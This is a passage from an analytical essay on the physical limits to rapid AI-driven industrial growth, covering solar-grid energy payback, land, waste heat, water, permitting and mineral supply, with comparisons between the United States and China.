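and the doubling time is at least 0.69 times the payback time, because new panels help to make the next ones. Any electricity used for other purposes makes growth slower than this. Cheaper robots or better management can't get round the limit unless they also reduce the energy needed to make a panel.

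The fourth instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long whole industries take to pay back their own inputs. Electricity generation with today's solar farms takes 1.57 years, which limits its growth to 0.64 a year. Machine tools are the next slowest, at 29 days. The whole solar-powered economy grows at 0.48 a year, so its electricity supply accounts for most of the slowness.

Fossil fuels limit growth much less. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, about 40 days, and the whole economy can grow at a rate of 1.15 a year with the leaner methods of the third instalment. Making energy free would raise this rate only to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machinery would then limit growth.

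### A solar grid that lasts one year

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months gains little from that durability, so Binder designs a system to last one year and take as little energy as possible to make.

The panel is a thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that machines would unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In a sunny place, a square metre would produce an average of 40 watts (40 joules a second) over day and night. Making it would take 4.08 million joules, which it would generate in 102,000 seconds, a little over a day.

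Building the rest of the system takes much more energy than making the film. Electricity has to reach factories and be available at night, so the design adds converters, 1,000 km of high-voltage line, and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. This brings the total to 0.9 million joules for each watt delivered, and the system delivers that much energy in 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the total goes into converters, cables and power lines.

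The smelters and factories that make the parts also take energy to build. One of Binder's aluminium smelting cells contains 2.6 trillion joules' worth of materials and processes about 62 trillion joules' worth of metal a year, so it has to run for 16 days to handle as much energy as went into it. Over a working life of years this hardly matters, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks most smelters are only weeks old. Binder includes this cost by making the payback time rise with the growth rate g:

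payback time = T + C·g

Here T is the 10.4 days for the grid itself, and C, which is 154 when time is in days, measures the energy tied up in factories. Setting g equal to 1 divided by the payback time gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in building and supplying the factories lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Binder finds that energy supply could still double in about a month even if materials took twelve days for each leg of their journey.

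Nobody has built any of this, and several parts don't yet work as the design requires. Perovskite cells made this way have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but manufacturers don't yet make them at scale, and the cells would have to survive a year of weather behind a very thin barrier. The batteries rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, but it would need to last for thousands. Binder used the AI model Claude to design much of the system and to estimate the weight of the factories. Most of those estimates are fairly close to today's equipment, but they have the delivery trucks recovering the energy used to make them 19 times as fast as the trucking industry does now.

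However, the doubling time would still be a matter of weeks even if some of these assumptions were badly wrong. If trucks performed no better than today's, it would rise from 13 days to about 16. If every part of the grid took five times as much energy to make as Binder estimates, it would be about six weeks. A more serious doubt is whether the rest of the economy could grow as fast. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might take longer to reproduce than the power system, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

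The design uses small amounts of caesium and iodine in the perovskite, and known reserves of both would run out at around 100 trillion watts, only two or three doublings from the world's present power use. Iodine is available from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks that a cell without caesium should be possible. Once growth stopped, the one-year panels would still need replacing every year. That would take only about 3% of the electricity they produced, but the country would have to recycle a huge quantity of plastic and metal or keep mining.

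### What a power delay does to a lead

Before full automation, slow construction of new electricity supply mainly affects which country automates fully first. China's advantage in construction is large but may not be decisive. The IEA expects the demand added by American data centres by 2030 to equal about 6% of the country's present electricity supply, and companies can build their own generators or put data centres abroad. Electricity would matter much more if training or running the most advanced AI took far more of it than the IEA expects, since China could supply it with little difficulty.

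Once robots can do the work, the first doubling of electricity supply becomes the main obstacle to an American lead. Suppose the United States automated fully while China did not, and China's electricity use kept growing by 5% a year. On Binder's figures, the United States would need five to six years to overtake China in electricity if plants ran as much as they do now, or a little over three if they ran round the clock and construction caused no delay. Electricity would limit growth from the start of this period, which counts against the view that limits come too late to matter. That view is more plausible for the years afterwards, because within about another four years, at current plant use, the United States could have four times as much electricity as China.

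China is unlikely to wait that long to automate. If it automated two years after the United States, the American economy would have grown by less than 40% by then, assuming output tracked electricity. China might also complete its own first doubling faster. Binder hasn't modelled the Chinese economy, but China makes more than half of the world's steel and most of its solar panels, so it has less machine-making industry to build before it can expand its power supply. This is a good argument that rivals catch up, but mainly because the follower starts with industries better suited to rapid growth, rather than because the leader runs out of resources.

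Foreign suppliers of power equipment would have some leverage in the early years. If the American government wanted to expand electricity supply quickly, it would depend on German and Japanese turbines and on Chinese parts for transformers and batteries. Losing any of these could make doubling the supply take longer than four years. The suppliers' leverage would probably shrink once the American machinery industry had doubled a few times, which Binder calculates would happen well before electricity supply doubled once.

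If something like the one-year solar grid works, electricity would no longer limit how fast the leader grows, but it would still limit how large the leader can get. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with the panels would produce about 6,000 trillion watts, a little over eight doublings from today's 18 trillion. At 16 days each, those doublings would take less than five months.

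## How much land, heat and water a country can spare

A country that could build power stations as fast as it liked would still need land for them and a way to get rid of the heat from the energy they supplied. The United States has room for enough of today's solar farms to double its electricity supply about seven times. Nuclear power would take up much less land but release more heat.

### How many doublings fit on the land

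Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, traced 736 American solar farms on satellite images and compared each one's area with its output. A typical farm with panels that follow the sun produces 0.97 GWh a year per hectare, an average of 11 watts per square metre over day and night. That area covers only the panels and the gaps between their rows, and most sites also include land that can't be built on. At one large farm in Nevada, the panels and gaps take up 69% of the site. If the typical share is a little over 70%, a whole site averages about 8 watts per square metre.

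The EIA expects the United States to generate about 4,540 TWh in 2026, including the power factories make for themselves, or an average of roughly half a terawatt (TW, a trillion watts). At 8 watts per square metre, solar farms would need 62,500 square kilometres to produce this, or 0.7% of the country's land. *Land Use & Solar Development*, from the American solar industry's trade body, SEIA, cites a government laboratory's figure of 0.6%. The country's land is about 146 times as large as 62,500 square kilometres, a little over 2⁷, so solar farms would cover all of it after about seven doublings of output.

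The table repeats the calculation for three other countries, using rounded figures for their land and electricity use and assuming the American yield. That assumption is reasonable for countries at similar latitudes, because Bolinger and Bolinger checked a few solar farms in Chile, Australia and Europe and found about the same panel capacity per hectare as in the United States.

| Country | Average electricity use (GW) | Share of land needed now | Doublings to fill a tenth of the land | Doublings to fill all of it |
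|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 | 0.7% | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| China | 1,190 | 1.6% | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Japan | 114 | 3.9% | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Singapore | 6.5 | 111% | none | none |

Singapore already uses more electricity than solar farms could produce if they replaced every building on the island. Japan's total land area could hold enough solar farms for almost five doublings of its electricity use, but about two-thirds of the country is forest, much of it on steep mountains. The remaining third has room for about three doublings.

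China is closer to its ceiling than the United States only because it already uses more electricity. The two countries have almost the same amount of land, so each could produce about 75 TW. If land were the only limit and they used the same panels, an American lead would disappear once both countries reached that ceiling.

A tenth of a country's land may be a more realistic limit for solar panels than all of it, and would allow the United States about four doublings of electricity. If output rose in step with electricity, four doublings would take a bloc from 60% of world output to 90% on Davidson's hyperbola. But the United States alone, starting from a quarter of world output, would need about 4.8 doublings to reach 90% even if output elsewhere didn't grow, and solar farms would then cover almost a fifth of the country. Land could therefore hinder an American attempt to outgrow the world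 alone, at least with today's panels.

These counts could be off by a doubling or so. Binder estimates that replacing fuel with electricity would raise demand by 42%, which would lower the counts by half a doubling, and a grid that ran only on sunlight would need extra panels for the winter. The yield of solar farms is also disputed. Miller and Keith, in *Observation-Based Solar and Wind Power Capacity Factors and Power Densities*, found an average of 5.4 watts per square metre across 1,150 American solar plants in 2016. Bolinger and Bolinger object that this figure relies on land data from an old study of a small sample, which included farms that hadn't been built yet. Even if Miller and Keith's lower figure were right, it would reduce the count for the United States by only 0.6 of a doubling, or about seven months of growth for an economy that doubles every year.

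### What better panels would add

A panel that produces twice as much electricity adds exactly one doubling, and ordinary progress adds much less. According to Bolinger and Bolinger, annual output per acre rose by 25% between 2011 and 2019 for new American solar farms whose panels track the sun, even though developers were moving to cloudier places. That is about a third of a doubling in eight years.

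Closing the gaps between panels would gain more. On solar farms where the panels turn to follow the sun, they cover only 25 to 40% of the ground when flat, because closer rows would shade each other in the morning and evening. Binder's thin plastic film would lie flat without gaps and yield about 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place, which would add 2.3 doublings.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman mentions an extreme theoretical limit of about 77% for solar panel efficiency, and thinks 40 or 50% would be enough for his argument. Sunlight on American ground averages roughly 180 watts per square metre, so 77% efficient panels with no gaps between them would yield about 140 watts per square metre. That is 17 times as much as today's solar farms yield, or four more doublings. Solar power on American land therefore couldn't support much more than eleven doublings in total, whatever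 the technology.

Four doublings would delay reaching the ceiling by only four years if the economy doubled every year, but they could greatly affect one country's lead over another. If the United States had Binder's film and China had only today's panels, the American land ceiling would be about five times as high as the Chinese one, until China learned to make the film too.

### Where the energy ends up

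Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes, its tyres and the air, and a lamp's light warms the walls. A little energy stays in products such as aluminium, and a little escapes into space as light. Because these exceptions are small, an economy that uses twice as much energy has to shed about twice as much heat.

Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that human energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Human changes to the climate, mainly greenhouse gases, had an effect equivalent to another 3.1 watts per square metre in 2025, according to IGCC, an annual update by climate scientists. Waste heat is about an eightieth of that. It would match the 2025 figure after a little more than six doublings of world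 energy use, if the energy came from fuel or nuclear reactors.

A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth would warm until it lost as much as it gained. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming can be written as

ΔT = T0 · [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where T0 is the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre and F is the absorbed sunlight. This gives about 0.3°C for each extra watt. But it leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (2024), a study of signs that might reveal distant civilisations, uses a standard climate figure of 0.75°C per watt that includes them.

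| Doublings of world energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4°C | 1.0°C |
| 7 | 5.1 | 1.5°C | 3.8°C |
| 9 | 20 | 6°C | 15°C |

With feedbacks, the heat starts to matter after energy use doubles about five times, to 32 times today's level. It would then add 1°C to the 1.4°C of warming people have already caused. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6°C might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. With feedbacks, it would take between seven and eight doublings for the heat to cause a rise that large.

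*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) estimates that direct heating becomes important at around 10¹⁶ watts, about nine doublings of power use away. A country would have to stop far short of that to remain habitable, since *Potential technosignature* calculates that the same amount of power would cause about 15°C of warming. Davidson and Hadshar's 100 trillion robots would also use 10¹⁶ watts.

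Much of the warming would come after the growth that caused it, because the oceans take decades or longer to warm fully. An economy that doubled every year could double several more times before people felt most of the warming from the earlier doublings.

Governments could offset some of the heat by reflecting more sunlight, perhaps with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Reflecting an extra 1% of incoming sunlight would cancel about 3.4 watts per square metre, roughly the waste heat after six doublings. Governments would have to continue for as long as the economy produced the heat, and the reflection could change rainfall in other countries.

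### Why solar adds less heat than nuclear

Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Solar panels use sunlight that was already arriving, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. If the ground reflects a share A of the light and the panels a share B, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the extra heat is

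extra heat = power produced · (A − B) / (1 − B)

If A is 0.3 and B is zero, each watt of solar power adds 0.3 watts of heat. Balbi and Lingam call this a lower bound because the formula treats every panel as perfectly efficient.

Real solar panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, which reduces their heat advantage over nuclear power but doesn't eliminate it. A panel that reflects 10% of the light adds 1.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity on bright desert that reflects 35%, and half a watt on grassland that reflects 20%. A nuclear plant adds about three watts, because it turns only a third of its heat into electricity and that electricity later becomes heat too. Fusion would be no better if it also made electricity by boiling water. A world that used solar power instead of nuclear could therefore double its electricity supply one to three more times before it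 produced the same amount of heat.

Heat could still limit the growth of a solar-powered world before it ran out of sunlight. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, or between eleven and twelve doublings. At that scale, by Balbi and Lingam's formulas, even perfect panels would warm the planet by about 10°C, not counting feedbacks.

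### Heat at home and heat abroad

These limits apply to the whole world, and one country could grow much further before reaching them. If the United States doubled its electricity supply seven times using only nuclear power, it would release about 190 TW of heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this is less than 0.4 watts per square metre, an eighth of the present human effect on the climate. The United States would need about ten doublings to match that effect by itself.

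But the heat wouldn't spread evenly, so the United States would probably warm sooner. Over American land alone, 190 TW is 21 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam mention climate simulations in which 1.2 watts per square metre over the continental United States and western Europe warmed those regions by about 0.5°C. If warming rose in proportion to the heat released, the United States would be about 2°C warmer after five doublings and 8 or 9°C warmer after seven. This crude extrapolation goes far beyond the range of the simulations, but it suggests that a leading country running on nuclear power would harm itself well before it did comparable harm to the rest of the world.

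Waste heat would become a problem first in small, dense countries. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbourhoods release from a few watts of heat per square metre in suburbs to several hundred in crowded city centres. Singapore's electricity use alone averages nearly 9 watts per square metre across the country. Five doublings would raise that average to about 280, comparable to a crowded city centre.

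A city can shed a lot of heat if the air keeps moving. Li and colleagues describe an 1878 calculation that London's coal fires and other sources released enough heat to warm the city's air by 1.4°C an hour. At that rate, London would have become more than 30°C hotter than the countryside within a day, which did not happen. But hotter cities use more air conditioning, which releases more heat outdoors.

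### Sharing the heat limit

Waste heat affects every country, so governments might agree to the heat quotas that Shulman suggests. Each country's share would depend heavily on how the quotas were set. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its output, so quotas in proportion to output would allow it six times as much heat as equal quotas per person, a difference of 2.6 doublings. Equal quotas per person would give China about four times as much as the United States.

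Shulman also mentions quotas based on past economic contribution, which would favour a leader. A country with 90% of world output would get about 20 times as much under this rule as the United States would under equal quotas per person. A country that far ahead would be unlikely to accept equal quotas per person unless its rivals could threaten something worse.

Without an agreement, the shared capacity for waste heat would go to whoever used it first. Rivals could still add heat, but they too would suffer from the extra warming. They would also have little time to negotiate. If world energy use doubled every year, waste heat would become a serious problem in less than a decade. By comparison, governments have been negotiating over greenhouse gases for more than thirty years. A shared limit could therefore help a leader keep its position, whereas a separate ceiling for each country has the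 opposite effect.

### Water

Industry uses most of its water to carry away heat or wash things. Data centres use it to cool computers, and chip factories use it mainly to rinse silicon wafers. A large chip factory needs several million gallons a day. Power stations withdraw much more. In 2015 they took about 40% of the 320 billion gallons that Americans withdrew each day, but they returned nearly all of it, somewhat warmer.

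Compared with these totals, AI uses little water. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from ITIF, a think tank that opposes caps on data centres, cites an estimate of 346 million gallons a year for Colossus 2, the AI company xAI's huge site in Memphis. That is a little under a million gallons a day, or three-millionths of national withdrawals. ITIF compares it with the water footprint of two and a half busy hamburger restaurants, most of it water used to raise cattle.

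The hamburger comparison is a good answer to fears about the national water supply, but it won't reassure people in Memphis much, because the water for beef comes from farms spread over a wide area, while a data centre may draw its cooling water from one city's supply. ITIF accepts that fast withdrawals can strain a dry region and that returning hot water to a river can harm its wildlife. Google reported in 2024 that it had replenished 18% of the water it consumed, and a year later it reported 64%, mainly by restoring wetlands and improving irrigation. These projects help only places that share the same rivers or aquifers.

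An operator can also save water by using more electricity. Evaporative cooling needs little power because each cubic metre of water that evaporates carries away about 680 kWh of heat. Dry cooling blows air over sealed pipes and consumes almost no water, but its fans and chillers use more electricity, especially on hot days. A country with plenty of power can therefore cope with a water shortage more easily than a country with plenty of water can cope with a power shortage.

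Desalination involves the same trade-off on a larger scale. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kWh, or half a percent of the heat the water can carry away by evaporating. Pumping it to a site a kilometre above sea level would roughly double the energy needed. Even then, using desalinated water for all of a country's cooling would add only about 1% to its electricity needs.

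Water shouldn't limit a country's overall growth if it has a coastline and enough power, though a fast-growing economy would have to build many desalination plants. If American electricity use doubled seven times, removing all the resulting heat by evaporation would take about 820 cubic kilometres of water a year, nearly twice what the country now withdraws for all purposes. Rivers and aquifers couldn't supply that much. Getting enough water would be harder inland than on the coast, but companies could build elsewhere or use dry cooling.

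### When people refuse the sites

Local opposition can block construction even in a country with plenty of empty land. In the United States, ITIF finds that worries about water, household bills and the grid are shaping proposals to restrict data centres. RAND estimates that permit reform could add up to 54 GW by 2030. That figure is a rough guide to how much capacity slow approvals hold back, although not all the delay comes from local opposition.

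Refusals like these could limit growth long before land or heat did. If American communities allowed solar farms on only 2% of the country's land, today's panels could supply only about three times the country's present electricity total. A rival country of the same size that allowed them on 20% of its land would have a ceiling ten times as high.

Shulman agrees that such restrictions can be expensive. He notes that legal limits on building have pushed housing in New York and San Francisco to several times its construction cost. But he expects governments to relax restrictions when much more is at stake. If the United Arab Emirates allowed automated industry and its income rose a hundredfold, voters elsewhere would see what they were giving up, and governments would fear falling behind militarily. He adds that AI could handle unlimited legal paperwork cheaply, though a project's opponents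 would presumably use AI for legal work too.

Nuclear power is a counterexample, since Germany and Japan turned against it despite its safety record. Shulman answers that they gave up only slightly cheaper and cleaner electricity, and that no country became militarily helpless by closing its reactors. The distinction is fair, but his argument depends on voters believing in the gains before they see them. The first few doublings may be the hardest to get approved, and a delay then could erase a leader's head start.

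Authoritarian governments may find it easier to override objections. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a government could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance first. China builds solar farms much faster than the United States, but it also makes most of the world's panels, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to its political system. The Chinese government also protects land itself to secure the food supply, requiring at least 1.2 million square kilometres, about an eighth of the country, to remain farmland.

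Democracies can also build quickly when a national government decides to. France launched its main nuclear building programme in 1974, and within about fifteen years it was getting roughly three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. The American federal government owns more than a quarter of the country's land, much of it in the sunny West, and can approve projects there with less involvement from local authorities. Even without Alaska, that land has room for nearly five doublings with today's solar farms, although it includes national parks and other places that Americans would be reluctant to give up.

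## Whether minerals are scarce or only concentrated

Power stations, factories and robots all contain metal, so a country with plenty of land could still run short of ore. Iron and aluminium are common enough for many doublings, but the world's copper may allow only about three. Governments worry more about gallium, graphite and the rare earths (a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strongest magnets). These are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to get, mainly because China does most of the refining.

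### Why poorer ore costs more

Producing metal takes two stages. Miners first dig up rock, grind it and separate out a concentrate, which for copper is about 30% metal. A smelter or refinery then turns the concentrate into pure metal. The second stage costs about the same whatever the ore, because the concentrate is always similar. The cost of the first stage depends on the ore's grade, the share of metal in it. Producing a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore at a grade of 0.5% and 400 tonnes at 0.25%.

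*The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that the mining equipment needed per tonne of metal doubles whenever the grade halves. It cites evidence of both smaller and larger increases in energy use. In a comparison of 34 metals, halving the grade raised energy use by only about 50%, because the figures included smelting. For mining and grinding alone, energy use more than doubled, because poor ore often holds its metal in smaller grains and needs finer grinding.

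Companies usually mine the richest deposits first, so ore grades fall over time. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. In Chile, the largest producer, the average grade fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013.

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that for the scarcer metals this gradual decline ends at a "mineralogical barrier". Above a grade of about 0.1%, copper forms its own minerals, in grains that a mill can separate out. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the whole rock chemically. Skinner thought little rock fell between these two types. Crossing the barrier would multiply the energy needed per tonne by 100 to 1,000. On his theory, nickel, cobalt, zinc, tin and lead have a similar barrier, but iron and aluminium are so common that their ores just get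 steadily poorer.

The barrier would slow growth less than one might expect. In Binder's model, the growth rate falls only from 0.788 to 0.751 a year if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc need twenty times as much equipment. If that pattern continued, a hundredfold increase would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 13, and a thousandfold increase to about three years. Manufacturers would switch to other metals long before these became a thousand times as expensive.

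### How much growth the ore allows

Binder estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need if the world economy were two, five or ten times its present size (1, 2.3 or 3.3 doublings).

| Metal | Twice today's economy | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
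| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (a rare earth) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron ore grades range only from about 30% to 65%, so even the worst ore needs only about twice as much digging as the best. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and the main cost of producing it is electricity, about 15 MWh per tonne, so a country with plenty of power can produce a lot of it.

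The copper figures follow from grades of 0.37%, 0.25% and 0.15%. The last is optimistic, because ordinary mills stop being practical at about 0.2%, and Binder accepts that the smooth trend has probably broken down by that grade. There may not be enough ore either. If the stock of copper in use grew with the economy, an economy ten times today's size would contain 8,000 million tonnes. All the copper already mined, plus the identified and undiscovered resources in the USGS figures, comes to about 5,800 million tonnes, enough for a little under three doublings of the stock in use today.

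Recycling would become a major source of minerals only once growth had stopped. Scrap comes from old goods, and an economy that doubles every year would have made far fewer goods a decade earlier. If copper products lasted ten years, the scrap available in any year would be about a thousandth of that year's demand.

Dysprosium keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures and makes up 2 to 4% of their weight. It is expensive for a different reason: rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, and very little of the mix is dysprosium. To get enough, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths and store or throw away what they couldn't sell. A fast-growing economy could do this if it had the ore and the refineries.

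### What substitutes cost

Aluminium is the main replacement for copper. It conducts 61% as well as copper of the same cross-section, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to match a copper one, but it still weighs only half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large and heavy, which matters little in a factory or a substation but would be a drawback in a robot's joints.

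Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size. Designers can also build motors without permanent magnets, with some loss of performance. Batteries that use iron and phosphate instead of cobalt already have a large share of the Chinese market.

These penalties are small enough that no single metal in the table looks likely to end growth in its first few doublings. But the estimates assume engineers have time to redesign the products. An economy that reached the copper limit in three years would have to redesign its motors, wiring and transformers, and convert the factories that make them, within that time.

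Binder's proposed solar grid, with plastic panels that last a year, shows how far careful design can stretch a scarce metal. The table shows how much metal the grid would need to supply today's world power use of 18 trillion watts, and to cover all the world's land. The last column shows how many times the grid's output could double from 18 trillion watts before it used up today's reserves, if it recycled its old panels and nobody used the metal for anything else.

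| Metal | For 18 trillion watts (million tonnes) | To cover all land (million tonnes) | World reserves (million tonnes) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 0.22 | 74 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 1,500 | 140 | 4.9 |
| Copper | 16 | 5,300 | 980 | 5.9 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 360 | 95 | 6.4 |
| Iron | 495 | 164,000 | 87,000 | 7.5 |

A grid that matched the world's current power use would need less copper than miners produce in a year. America's copper reserves of 47 million tonnes would be enough for about 100 times its current electricity supply, or 6.7 doublings. China's 41 million tonnes would allow only 5.3 doublings, because China already uses more electricity than America. In both countries, factories, vehicles and buildings would compete for the same copper.

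### Who mines and who refines

A country cut off from trade has to rely on its own ore and refineries, and world totals don't measure either. The table's figures for American import dependence, the largest miners' shares and gallium come from USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). The other refining shares are International Energy Agency figures reported in BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a briefing from a Bank of Finland research institute.

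| Mineral | US net imports as a share of use | Largest miner and its share | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 57% | Chile, 23% | 47% |
| Nickel | 41% | Indonesia, 67% | 31% |
| Cobalt | 79% | Congo, 74% | 76% |
| Lithium | over 50% | Australia, 32% | 74% |
| Natural graphite | 100% | China, 78% | 94% (battery grade) |
| Rare earths | 67% | China, 69% | 84% (magnet metals) |
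| Gallium | 100% | by-product | 99% |
| Germanium | over 50% | by-product | largest producer, total unknown |

China is the largest refiner of all of these except nickel, where Indonesia leads, and Chinese companies control about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity. Refining has become slightly more concentrated. Across the main energy minerals, the leading country's average share rose from 68% in 2020 to 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

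A country with its own ore may still depend on imports if it refines too little of it. In 2025, American mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare earths, and the country used 27,000 tonnes of refined compounds and metals. It refined only 8,900 tonnes, so it imported two-thirds of what it used. Similarly, the United States exports a third of its mined copper as unrefined concentrate, has only two smelters that process ore, and imports 1.7 million tonnes of refined copper.

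China has the opposite problem. Its refineries produced 14 million tonnes of copper in 2025, but its mines produced 1.8 million. The rest came from scrap and foreign ore. China also refines three-quarters of the world's cobalt but mines less than 1% of it. If all trade in minerals stopped, the United States would have rare-earth and copper ore that it couldn't refine, and China would have idle copper and cobalt refineries. Both would be short of nickel and cobalt ore.

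Geology doesn't explain where refineries are. China's share of world copper smelting capacity rose from about 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025, though its ore didn't become richer. The IEA finds that refineries outside the dominant refining country cost from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. The gap comes from higher costs for equipment, construction, energy and raw materials, and in some cases only a handful of companies outside China make the machinery. Robots and cheap power would reduce some of these costs anywhere. But China's export controls have made a supplier's refusal to sell a practical concern, and a refusal would still do harm until new refineries opened.

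The scarce minerals are therefore quite different from the concentrated ones. At current mining rates, copper reserves would last 43 years, and many countries mine copper. Graphite reserves would last about 170 years and rare earth reserves over 200, but one country refines most of each. Refiners can also make synthetic graphite from petroleum coke, so a country with no graphite deposits need not go without. Cobalt and nickel come closest to being both scarce and concentrated. Each has less than 40 years of reserves, and one country dominates the mining of each.

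### Metals that come only with other metals

No mine produces gallium as its main product. The metal occurs at about 50 parts per million in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Germanium comes mainly from zinc ore and coal, and most cobalt comes from copper and nickel ore. The IEA notes that the supply of such by-products responds weakly to their own price.

The more of the by-product refiners now waste, the less serious this is. The 440 million tonnes of bauxite mined in 2025 contained about 22,000 tonnes of gallium, of which refiners recovered 900. Output could grow up to 24-fold, or 4.6 doublings, before anyone needed more bauxite. No process would recover all the gallium, but the shortage is clearly of recovery equipment rather than ore.

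By-products are also less of a problem for an economy in which everything grows together. If copper output doubles, so does the cobalt that comes with it. By-products can run short when demand for them grows faster than demand for the main metal, or when manufacturers stop using the main metal. An economy that replaced copper with aluminium could recover more gallium but less cobalt and less tellurium, a copper by-product that some solar panels need.

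To produce its own germanium or gallium, a country needs a smelter that can recover the metal as well as a mine. One mine in Alaska produces zinc concentrate containing germanium, and some of the concentrate goes to Canada, where a refinery recovers the germanium. American zinc ore can contain as much gallium as bauxite, but the USGS reports that no American plant recovers any. The United States hasn't produced gallium from ore for almost forty years.

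### One country's share of world output

A country that can buy abroad is limited by world production instead of its own. Suppose it uses a fraction f of everything the world produces, and world production stays constant. After n doublings it uses f · 2^n of the total, so it needs all of it after

n = log2(1/f)

doublings. A country that uses a sixteenth of the world's supply would need the whole supply after four. The table applies this to the United States, using USGS figures for 2025. The agency doesn't publish American use of lithium or germanium.

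| Mineral | US use (tonnes) | World output (tonnes) | US share | Doublings until the US needs all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2,200,000 | 23,000,000 | 9.6% | 3.4 |
| Rare earths | 27,000 | 390,000 | 6.9% | 3.9 |
| Nickel | 220,000 | 3,900,000 | 5.6% | 4.1 |
| Natural graphite | 71,000 | 1,800,000 | 3.9% | 4.7 |
| Cobalt | 9,600 | 310,000 | 3.1% | 5.0 |
| Gallium | 19 | 900 | 2.1% | 5.6 |

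China already uses more than half of the world's copper, aluminium, nickel and steel, so it would need everything the world produces of each in less than one doubling. The United States could double its use two or three more times than China before reaching that point, because it makes fewer things. If both countries doubled their copper use every year, together they would need all the world's mine output within about nine months.

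The American figures overstate the room for growth because they leave out the metal in imported cars, phones and machines. If the United States made these goods itself, its share would be higher. China has more room than its figures suggest, because much of its metal leaves the country in exports, and a government that wanted faster growth at home could keep it. The American rare-earth figure also depends heavily on the year chosen. Use tripled in 2025 as companies imported more low-value compounds, and the 2024 figures would have given 5.4 doublings.

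A more serious problem is that metal use would at first grow much faster than the economy. In the fastest-growing mix of industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, metal production rises from 0.6% of American output to 6.7%, an elevenfold increase. If copper use rose by as much, the United States would need slightly more than the world's present mine output before its economy had doubled. Much of the extra metal would be steel and aluminium, so copper use might rise less. Even so, the 3.4 doublings of copper use in the table could happen within the first one or two doublings of total output.

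World production would also grow, but at an ordinary pace this would make almost no difference. If copper mining doubled every thirty years while American use doubled every year, the United States would need the world's entire output only about six weeks later than if mining stayed constant. Even without a robot boom, the IEA expects existing and planned mines to fall 25% short of copper demand in 2035. The leader would have to open new mines far faster than anyone does now, or outbid nearly every other buyer.

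An economy that had to rely on its own copper deposits would still be better placed in the United States than in China. China's reserves would supply its present refinery output for three years, or for 1.6 years if that output doubled annually. America's reserves would last 5.3 years if its refinery output doubled annually, or four years if its total copper use, which is much larger, did so. Reserves and resources together come to more than 275 million tonnes in the United States, according to the news report *US has second-longest mine development timeline in the world, S&P Global says*. That would supply American use for about six and a half years if use doubled annually, provided companies could open the mines in time.

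### From discovery to mine

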